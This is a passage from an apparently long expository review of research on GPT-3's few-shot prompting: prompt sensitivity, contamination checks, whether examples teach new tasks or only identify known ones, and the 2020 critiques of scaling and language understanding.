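Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, asked whether larger models would cure the problem. They took sets of four examples and tried up to 24 possible orders of each on models from 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews the spread almost disappeared, falling from a standard deviation of 10.7 points at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.6 at 175 billion. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the largest model still had a spread of 7.3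 points. (To save money they tried only two sets of examples and 12 orders with this model.)

An order of examples that worked well on a small model did not reliably work on a larger one. The correlation between the orders' performance at 2.7 billion parameters and at 175 billion was only 0.05. One order that gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% on the next size down.

Even the averages could differ widely between research groups. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 45% on CB in Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected tests and 75% in Lu and colleagues'. The two groups worded their prompts and drew their examples differently, which presumably explains the gap.

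### Who chose the prompt, and with what data

Few-shot accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, so people try several prompts and use labelled examples to pick the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that those examples should count towards the number a method learns from. They said that a method that uses hundreds of labels to pick a prompt with 32 examples does not really learn from 32 examples. They noted that Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise GPT-3's accuracy on development sets.

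To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues used LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, with 41 kinds of fact, such as people's places of birth. For each kind, they had about 12 prompt wordings and only five labelled examples for choosing among them. One way to choose is cross-validation, which hides one example, puts the other four in the prompt, checks how well the model predicts the hidden one, and repeats this for each example. They did this with nine models, from one with 82 million parameters up to GPT-3.

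The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, and recovered only 20 to 40% of the difference between an average wording and the best. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for picking at random. About one time in 20, it picked a wording 40% worse than average. Using as many as 40 examples to choose the wording did not clearly help, at least in the smaller models where Perez and colleagues could afford to try it.

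The 5 to 7 points probably overstate the problem a little, because the "best" wording was the one that scored highest on the test questions themselves, so some of its advantage must be luck. Subtracting that much from GPT-3's score would still erase its 2.8-point lead over BERT-Large on SuperGLUE. It would cast less doubt on the finding that larger models score higher, because Brown and colleagues used the same prompt formats for all eight sizes.

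The criticism also applied to fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues doubted that anyone could have designed methods as elaborate as PET without checking them against extra labels. They took ADAPET, a successor to PET that scored about 77 on the SuperGLUE development sets, and chose two of its training settings using only the 32 examples. Its average fell to about 73, the same as GPT-3's. So by 2021, nobody had a reliable figure for how well any of these methods worked with only 32 labels.

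### How the objection looks in 2026

In the LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist judged that on tasks such as WiC, GPT-3's curve was mostly flat and the gap to fine-tuning was unlikely to close. As a forecast about prompting in general, this has held up poorly. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Tang, Tuncel and colleagues tested seven newer models on sorting written software requirements into those about what a program must do and those about qualities such as speed or security. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 each reached an F1 score of 95 from prompts alone. The best of several fine-tuned relatives of BERT had scored 94.

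A model less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size had caught up with specialised systems at the task they were designed for, though a one-point lead on one dataset means little. For each requirement, software searched a pool of labelled data for the most similar examples, and Tang and colleagues picked the number of examples that worked best, so the prompts were not few-shot in Perez and colleagues' sense. The model had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on how to carry out requests. The improvement since 2020 therefore does not come from pretraining and prompting alone.

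Instruction tuning has made examples less important, because a plain request is often enough to tell a model what to do. Extra examples can also hurt. On the larger of the two datasets in Tang and colleagues' 2025 study, four of the seven models, including GPT-4o, peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. The smallest model declined from the start, while Mistral 7B kept improving. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which long-context models kept gaining from hundreds of examples when there were many categories to learn. Schick and Schütze had complained in 2020 that for some SuperGLUE tasks even 32 examples would not fit into GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, but several of the models in the 2025 study could take in 128,000.

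The complaint that scores depend too much on the prompt has held up much better. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which prompt formats with the same meaning gave scores up to 76 points apart, and rewording the questions changed which model scored best. It concludes that ordinary instruction tuning raises the average score but leaves most of the sensitivity. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character separating the examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that finding an order of examples that works well in general is still difficult.

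These are mostly worst cases, and many come from models that are now old. Better models show signs of improvement. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to formatting than GPT-3.5, but still affected by it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites another in which the order of examples mattered much less when there were hundreds of them. A careful tester in 2026 still has to try several prompts and report the spread of scores, which few people did in 2020.

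Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the mixed results of earlier comparisons between fine-tuning and prompting to unequal conditions. Some studies gave one method more examples or a larger model, and others cut the fine-tuning short. Ghosh and colleagues invented languages with exact grammars, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and gave both methods the same sample strings. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a grammatical string than to one with a single token added, removed or replaced, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

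After fine-tuning on 512 strings, all 18 models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 to 0.78, and newer models were not always better than older ones. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting, and its lead grew with more strings, although three models came close to it with prompts alone. The two methods did equally well on languages whose grammars differed slightly from the one in the examples. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters or had been instruction-tuned, so the leading models of 2026 might do better from a prompt.

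nostalgebraist's practical advice therefore still holds under the conditions he had in mind: for a fixed task with plenty of labelled data, fine-tuning is usually the better choice. He was also right that the 2020 scores were a poor measure of what GPT-3 could do. His mistake was to treat the gap between prompting and fine-tuning as a lasting feature of the approach, when part of it came from badly calibrated answers and short prompts, and much of the rest from a model that nobody had yet trained to follow instructions.

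## 2020 to 2026: the objection that examples identify a known task and teach nothing new

A high few-shot score does not show that the examples taught the model anything. Fifty solved sums in a prompt might show a model how to add, or they might only indicate that another sum comes next, which the model then solves entirely with skills from pretraining. Using the examples to acquire a new rule is called task learning, and using them to identify a task the model can already do is called task recognition. Both raise the score without changing the weights, so the score alone does not show which one occurred.

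The difference matters for the argument that Gwern and others based on GPT-3. If a prompt can only select among tasks that pretraining has covered, the model is limited to those tasks. A model that really learns from prompts could also do new ones, which is what researchers had wanted from meta-learning agents.

Brown and colleagues raised this doubt in their list of limitations, where they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data already contains examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They expected GPT-3's position to vary by task. They reasoned that translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed most likely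 to be learned from scratch. They added that it is not even clear what people learn from scratch.

Rohin Shah had asked in his newsletter why GPT-3 should need 50 examples to work out that it should be adding. The paper's one-shot scores suggest that it mostly didn't. After a single example, GPT-3 got 99.6% of two-digit additions right, almost as many as after 50. The questions already contained the word "plus", so the example probably helped by showing that the answer should be an exact number rather than by revealing the operation.

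Three-digit addition is harder to explain this way. GPT-3 scored 65.5% on it with one example, about 15 points less than with 50. The operation is the same in both cases, so identifying it can hardly account for the difference. GPT-3 may have learned something about adding from the extra examples. They may also have made it clearer that the text was a list of correct sums rather than one with mistakes.

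### Had GPT-3 seen the answers?

The most deflating explanation would be contamination, meaning that GPT-3's training text contained the test questions with their answers. OpenAI tried to prevent this before training by filtering out runs of 13 words that the training text shared with a benchmark, along with some of the surrounding text. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much.

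Brown and colleagues therefore tried to measure the damage. They flagged every test question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words long, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions. On a quarter of the benchmarks the search flagged more than half of the questions, yet most scores hardly moved:

| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score on unflagged questions |
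|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| SAT analogies | 1% | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 94% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Anagrams with two letters fixed at each end | 7% | 40.2 | 37.4 |

Where scores did fall, memorised answers were not always the reason. For DROP, the matching documents contained the passages but none of the questions or answers. The flagged anagrams were mostly trivial ones, such as "kayak = kayak", so removing them left a harder test. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop despite having far less capacity to memorise, which suggests that the flagged questions were easier. Winograd is the clearest case of contamination, because 132 of its 273 items were in the training text, although in a different format.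 Brown and colleagues marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk. They dropped five other benchmarks because the training data contained almost all of their text.

A search like this misses reworded questions. The unflagged questions might also be easier than the flagged ones, which would hide the benefit of memorising. But the difference in difficulty would have to roughly cancel that benefit on dozens of benchmarks, so memorised answers probably explain little of GPT-3's overall performance.

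The separate search for arithmetic problems, which had found few of the three-digit additions, found only 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. It covered only two forms, one with a symbol and one with a word such as "plus", so it would have missed the sums in a table of accounts. Still, there are a million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000, and it is unlikely that most of them appear on the web with their sums.

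Brown and colleagues also took GPT-3's failures to carry digits as a sign that it was calculating. That evidence is weaker, because a model that had memorised only the sums of single digits and applied them column by column would also fail to carry. But GPT-3 must have done more than that, since it got every two-digit addition right.

### Common numbers and rare ones

A model can depend on its training text without having memorised any test question. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked for this dependence in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* by testing three EleutherAI models, whose training data, unlike GPT-3's, is public. They counted how often each number occurred in that data and compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

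The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. Given two examples, it got 36% of multiplications right when the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. But its accuracy was 78 points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the least common tenth. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions with 23 and questions with 24. On addition problems, GPT-J got 88% right, and the gap between common and rare numbers was 17 points.

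Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the difference. Common numbers are often small or round, and people find those easier too. But someone who knows long multiplication should not find 23 much harder than 24, so whatever GPT-J had learned was less consistent across numbers than a general method. In most of their tests, the gap between common and rare numbers widened with more examples, so the extra examples mainly helped with numbers that were frequent in the training data.

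In another test, they replaced the word "plus" with "#", so that only the examples showed which operation to use. With 16 examples, GPT-J's accuracy on addition was 26%, compared with 89% when the question contained "plus". GPT-J could evidently add, but could not reliably tell from 16 examples that it should. Recognising a known task from examples can therefore be difficult, at least for a model of this size.

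### Task recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, expressed the idea of task recognition mathematically. They start by observing that a document usually keeps to one subject and one pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which pattern the text so far is following.

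The same inference can make a prompt work. Suppose that the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". The earlier lines fit the pattern of biographies, so "Polish" becomes the likeliest continuation. Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an average over all the patterns, or tasks, that the model knows:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

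The first factor is the answer the model would give if it were sure of the task. The second is the probability of the task given the prompt, which each example updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that a model knows two tasks, A and B. Before it reads any examples, B has a probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9 against it. Suppose also that each example in the prompt is four times likelier under B than under A. Every example then multiplies the odds on B by four:

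| Examples read | Odds on B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |

If the model does B perfectly and A's answers are wrong, its performance will climb steeply with the number of examples. A graph of that performance would look like a learning curve, even though the model has learned no new rule and could already do B before it read the prompt.

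The number of examples needed depends on how strongly each one favors one task over others. If each were only 10% more likely under B, the model would need about 50 of them to reach a probability of 0.93. Solved sums should favor one task much more strongly than that. But every join between two examples is misleading evidence, because no ordinary biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still identifies the right task if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence, some of it in the questions as well as the answers.

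They also tested the theory by building an artificial language, with text generated by five hidden patterns, and training small networks on about 10 million tokens of it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When all the training text followed a single pattern, examples in the prompt did not help. When the prompt followed a pattern absent from training, the network never learned it, however many examples it received, so in this artificial setting the examples only identified known patterns and taught nothing new, as the objection claims.

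Real language models fit the theory only roughly. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction as more data of the same kind arrives, because it would already have adjusted the forecast. *AutoElicit* (2024), which reviews this debate, reports that researchers have found language models breaking this rule and have concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

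An exactly Bayesian model might still learn new tasks, so the formula alone does not settle the dispute. The answer depends on how broad a family of tasks the model can choose from. Updating the probabilities of a short list of stored tasks is recognition, but if the hypotheses include every possible straight line, finding the one that fits the examples is what statisticians ordinarily call learning. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers (the type of network used in GPT-3) that behaved like a Bayesian predictor and generalised to kinds of function absent from their pretraining.

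### What happens when the labels are wrong

Altering the examples is a direct way to test whether a model learns from them or only recognises a task it already knows. If the model uses labelled film reviews only to recognise that it should judge reviews, incorrect labels should not matter much.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that it hardly mattered whether the labels on a prompt's examples were correct. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on as many as 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Scores generally stayed well above those for prompts with no examples.

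Other parts of the examples mattered more. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. When Min and colleagues removed the pairing and gave only texts or only labels, the examples became roughly useless. The models seem to have picked up what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels in the prompt, their models did not learn new tasks.

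Some of their results give reason for caution. Even with correct labels, several of the smaller models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets, so wrong labels could do little further harm there. There were also exceptions to the averages. With GPT-J, random labels lowered scores by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and using only wrong labels lowered them by nearly 10 points across several classification tasks. For GPT-3 itself, the evidence comes from only six datasets.

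In 2023, a team at Google got what looks like the opposite result. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reversed the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the model's answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the example labels would keep its score, while one that learned the reversed rule would fall below 50%.

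With reversed labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across six tasks. Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%, while small models barely changed. GPT-3 was in between, falling only to about 50%, the level of guessing. Lu, Chen and colleagues therefore group it with the small models. But although GPT-3 had not learned the new rule, it was not simply ignoring the examples, since the reversed labels changed many of its answers.

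They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no hint of the task, so the model had to learn from the examples which kind of text goes with each word. Large models lost little accuracy and gained more from additional examples than small ones did. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored at about chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

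Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from model size. Min and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-3, and up to that size the results are compatible. The PaLM models are better evidence of the effect of size than text-davinci-002, because they shared their training data and differed only in size. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also differed from GPT-3 in its training.

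The rest comes from the difference between random labels and reversed ones. Suppose a reader expects one label in five to be a mistake and starts out a million to one in favour of the labels having their usual meanings rather than swapped ones. Each correct label multiplies those odds by four, and each wrong label divides them by four. Sixteen random labels mostly cancel out. At least 13 would have to be wrong to change the reader's mind, which happens in about one prompt in a hundred. Sixteen reversed labels shift the odds by a factor of 4¹⁶, or more than four billion, so the reader concludes that the meanings have been swapped.

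This reader would do almost as well with random labels in Min and colleagues' test and would still learn from labels. The random-label results therefore show that a model has a strong prior about what "positive" means, not that it is unable to learn a different meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse on tasks they could do at all, so sensitivity to labels was not limited to Google's and OpenAI's largest models.

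Lu, Chen and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning what labels such as "foo" and "bar" stood for, but worse at following reversed labels. Its accuracy against the original labels never fell clearly below chance, as it would have if the model had followed the reversed ones. Instruction tuning had strengthened the model's ability to learn from examples, but had strengthened its reliance on ordinary word meanings more.

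### Small transformers that learn functions from a prompt

Researchers can't cleanly test whether a language model learns a new task from examples, because its training text is too large for them to be sure which tasks it contains. They have therefore trained small transformers on numerical problems, where they control every task in the training data.

A standard problem uses linear functions. The program picks hidden multipliers at random, say 2 and −1, and produces examples by multiplying each input number by its multiplier and adding up the results. The prompt might contain (3, 0) → 6 and (0, 4) → −4, followed by (2, 5). The first example shows that one multiplier is 2, and the second shows that the other is −1, so the answer is 2 × 2 − 5 = −1. Each prompt has new multipliers, which can take any value, so the network will almost never see the same function twice and cannot succeed by looking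 up a stored one.

Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained from scratch on such problems predict about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data. (Lu, Chen and colleagues summarise the result.) This is task learning, because the rule is new each time and the network finds it from the examples without changing its weights.

Later work suggests how a network with fixed weights might learn from examples. In gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, a program starts with a guess, measures its errors on the examples and adjusts the guess to reduce them. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a thesis on the theory of in-context learning, reviews proofs that each layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step. The network holds the adjusted guess in its temporary activity, so its weights do not need to change. Trained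 transformers' predictions also closely match those of gradient descent and related methods. This match does not prove that the networks work the same way inside, but it shows that fixed weights do not rule out learning.

These networks do not always learn the general method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on a limited number of tasks and tested them on new ones from the same family. In one version, each task is an urn that holds several kinds of ball in fixed proportions. The network receives a series of draws and predicts the next one.

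Wurgaft and colleagues compared the networks with two ideal strategies. A memorising strategy averages the contents of the training urns that best fit the draws. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture and relies on counting. If there are eight kinds of ball and 9 of the first 12 draws are red, it adds one imaginary ball of each kind to the count and gives red a probability of (9 + 1) / (12 + 8), or 0.5. It works equally well for urns that were not in the training set.

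The networks behaved like the memorising strategy when there were few training tasks and like the generalising one when there were many. The same happened with linear functions and a classification problem. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A list of tasks predicts the training data better, but it gets more complicated with every task added, while a general method stays the same size.

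This probably explains why Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new patterns, since their training text contained only five. It also supports Gwern's guess, part of his argument for pretraining on varied text, that enough different tasks would push a network towards a general way of learning. But he had expected networks to memorise first and find the general method later. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with an intermediate number of tasks, networks generalised early in training, then switched to memorising and got worse at new tasks.

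These experiments show that a transformer can learn from a prompt, but not that pretraining on text makes it do so. The results don't carry over directly to GPT-3. The small networks were trained only to predict the next answer in a sequence of examples, whereas GPT-3 trained on ordinary prose. They usually received numbers as numbers, while a language model reads digits as pieces of text. Their test tasks came from the same narrow family as their training tasks, as in RL². Nobody can count the tasks in a web archive, so nobody knows whether a given GPT-3 skill comes from memorising or generalising.

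### Induction heads

Researchers have found a mechanism inside language models that helps connect the two. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that let it draw on earlier parts of the text when processing the current token. Some, called induction heads, continue patterns by copying. Olsson and colleagues described them in 2022 as a basis for in-context learning.

Suppose a text contains the invented word "Gigamuru", split into the tokens "Gig" and "amuru", and that "Gig" has just appeared for a second time. An induction head works with a partner in an earlier layer:

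1. The partner head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The first "amuru" therefore carries the information that "Gig" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Gig", the induction head searches the earlier text for a token with that record, and finds "amuru".
3. It copies what it found into the prediction, which makes "amuru" a likelier next token.

The procedure needs no knowledge of the word, so it works even if "Gigamuru" never appeared in the training data. In pretraining, the model learned a general rule that whatever followed a token last time will probably follow it again. This rule helps predict ordinary text because names and phrases recur. This is one way that training on prose, without any tasks designed to teach learning, can produce a mechanism for using new information in a prompt.

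Copying falls well short of learning a rule. An exact match helps with a repeated name, but a film review in a test is new. To classify it, an attention head would have to match it to earlier reviews with similar meanings and copy their labels. Even that would only imitate the nearest example, and it would not find the coefficients of a linear function.

### Language models tested on new functions and odd labels

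In 2026, two studies ran tests of this kind on language models trained on ordinary text, with contrasting results. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 49 input-output pairs from a randomly drawn curve and asked for the output at a new point. A program generated new curves for the test, so no web page could have contained them.

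The models' errors shrank as they received more examples, and shrank faster for smooth curves than for jagged ones. The errors generally came close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that had an advantage because it was given the smoothness of the curves. The models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters did better than the one with 8 billion, but the larger two did not differ significantly.

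Akata and colleagues also point out that the models did much better than a rule that repeats the output of the nearest example. But that rule is a weak baseline. At the noise level they give, which is as large as the variation in the curves themselves, always answering with the average would do at least as well. The drop in errors with more examples is stronger evidence. It suggests that language models can fit new numerical functions from a prompt, although smooth curves in general are familiar from pretraining.

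The other study, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), shows how badly the examples can mislead. It gave six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters a very easy task, such as completing "barks, fetches sticks:" with "dog" or "cat". With a balanced set of eight examples, accuracy on the dog items was between 51% and 86%. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", it fell to 12% or less. The largest model got 42% right when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were.

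Liu then used nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb") with no consistent link to the descriptions. The models gave these five words 42 to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. In one small model, Liu could read the correct answer almost perfectly from the middle layers, but the later layers replaced it with a word from the examples.

Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. The result can also be read differently, since eight examples with answers from the same small set are good evidence that the next answer will come from that set, and a sensible reader might also conclude that "dog" is not an allowed answer. Either way, the results fit with Min and colleagues' finding that the set of possible answers is one of the main things a model gets from its examples. They are awkward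 for the view that examples only point to a task the model already knows, since no familiar task has "vex" as the answer to "barks, fetches sticks".

### A verdict for each kind of task

For factual questions and translation, the objection is right almost by definition. Sixty-four sentence pairs cannot contain all the vocabulary of French, and an example question about a painter does not help GPT-3 answer one about a river. The examples could only show GPT-3 which task to do and what style to answer in.

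The objection is mostly right about sorting texts into familiar categories, at least for GPT-3. The examples showed the model which labels to use and how to format them, but it had already learned what a positive review was during pretraining. Later models could learn reversed or arbitrary labels from the prompt, so this was a limit of GPT-3 and smaller models, not of few-shot prompting.

GPT-3's skill at arithmetic also came from pretraining, and it may have been uneven, as GPT-J's was. One example was enough for GPT-3 to use the skill on two-digit sums. The further gain from more examples on three-digit sums might be learning, but nobody has shown that it is.

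The word puzzles and invented words are the best evidence that GPT-3 itself learned something from its prompts. It could rarely solve the puzzles from an instruction alone, and the contamination search found few real unscramblings in the training text. GPT-3 had surely seen the component operations, such as copying letters and skipping punctuation. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unfamiliar task by combining such familiar operations, which would put the puzzles somewhere in the middle of Brown and colleagues' spectrum.

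The clearest evidence that language models can learn a new task from examples comes from tests with arbitrary labels or newly sampled functions, on models other than GPT-3. The 2020 claim that GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples therefore went well beyond what its scores could support. Much of what it did was find the right skill among the many it had already learned, which Brown and colleagues thought would be an advance in itself. But the stronger form of the objection, that no language model can learn a new rule from a prompt, has turned out to be false.

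## 2020 to 2026: the objections that text prediction cannot yield understanding and that scaling would stall

In 2020 several critics thought that no language model could understand what the words in its prompt refer to, even if it could pick up a new rule from them, and that training on more text would not help. Many of them also expected larger models to stop being worth the cost. People still confuse the two claims, but a model could keep improving without understanding meaning, or understand a little and still stop improving.

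Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues raised both objections in *Experience Grounds Language*, published in April 2020. They argued that a system needs experience of the physical and social world to learn what language means, and they took recent benchmark results as a sign that scaling up text prediction was producing smaller and smaller gains. The claim about scale was easier to test, and OpenAI tested it a month later with GPT-3.

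### Diminishing returns on LAMBADA

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of passages from novels. Its creators kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone, so a model has to keep track of what came earlier. Shortly before GPT-3, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 66.5%, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, about twice as large, scored 68.0%. Bisk and colleagues considered 1.5 points a small gain for doubling the model's size and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

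Brown and colleagues quoted this passage and reported that GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. The share of wrong answers had fallen from 32% to under 14%.

More than half of the gain came from the examples. The answer to a LAMBADA question must be exactly one word that ends the passage, but the passage itself doesn't indicate this, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Examples with a blank at the end make the requirement clear. With them, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78.1%, ten points more than Turing-NLG, a model six times the size, had scored without them. Part of the apparent plateau therefore came from how people gave the test.

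The forecast was more reasonable than this makes it look. Between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, the LAMBADA score without examples rose from 72.5% to 76.2%, or about one point per doubling. That is no better than the rate of improvement Bisk and colleagues had found disappointing. They were about right on the rate, but underestimated how much several small gains would add up to and how much a clearer prompt would help. LAMBADA was also a narrow test to base a forecast on. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern complained that such scores would not lead anyone to expect GPT-3's jokes and creative writing.

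In October 2020, commenting on discouraging tests of GPT-3 for medical use, Yann LeCun wrote on Facebook that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. The planes might break altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach. This view predicts better benchmark scores, so they can't count against it. To test it, someone would have to specify in advance an achievement that, according to LeCun, scaling can't reach.

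nostalgebraist risked more in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language tasks one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or even GPT-2. In his view, scale mostly made existing strengths more reliable and easier to use. A model that did something of a new kind would prove him wrong, at least if scale was the reason.

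### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument about meaning is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU*, published in July 2020. The paper discusses BERT and GPT-2 rather than GPT-3, but the argument applies to any system trained only to predict text.

They call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, written as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent a speaker could use e to convey. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, has an actual window in mind. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Text contains expressions but no intents, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn how the two connect.

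Their thought experiment starts with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and cannot see the islands. After listening for a long time, O can predict B's replies well. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes smoothly, because A mostly wants company and any coherent reply will do. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but B used to praise A's ideas in reply to similarly worded messages, so O does the same. A accepts the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O fails at this task because it cannot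 connect the words to bears or sticks. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller's story includes a prediction about behaviour, unlike many arguments of this kind. They expected a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test, because people always have new things to say and the system would need to memorise infinitely many replies. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, by contrast, a man answers Chinese questions by following rules, without knowing any Chinese, and Searle assumes that the answers are good.

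They also replied to the obvious objection that language models learn from an enormous amount of text. They wrote that the octopus can listen for as long as it likes, and the quantity makes no difference. But the web differs from the islanders' gossip in kind as well as quantity. It has instructions for making weapons and accounts of people meeting bears, which a model could combine into useful advice. Such advice would not prove that the model understood, but having those texts makes the bear a much easier test for GPT-3 than for the octopus.

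In a second thought experiment, a model trains on all the valid Java programs on GitHub, without any data from running them, and someone then asks it to work out a program's output. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair. Their point is that the training data lacks what the model would need.

Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. GPT-3's arithmetic makes that condition doubtful. A solved sum on a web page resembles a unit test because it pairs an expression with its value. OpenAI gave GPT-3 no special means of recognising sums, yet the model learned to add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Ordinary text evidently contains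 more of what Bender and Koller thought was missing than their examples suggest, although they could reply that the written result of a sum, such as "124", is only more form.

### Grape juice and a dining table

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) relied on examples instead of a general argument. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories that any adult could finish sensibly. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, you want to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, then had you cut the door in half with a table saw and take away the top half.

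Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go together and nothing about the world. They compared its writing to "a massive act of cutting and pasting". They also made the claim about scale: a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". (It was the number of parameters that had grown a hundredfold. The amount of text had grown much less.)

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. They published all 157 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers they called flawed. They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the questions to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question the game answered reasonably and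 did not record how many they dropped.

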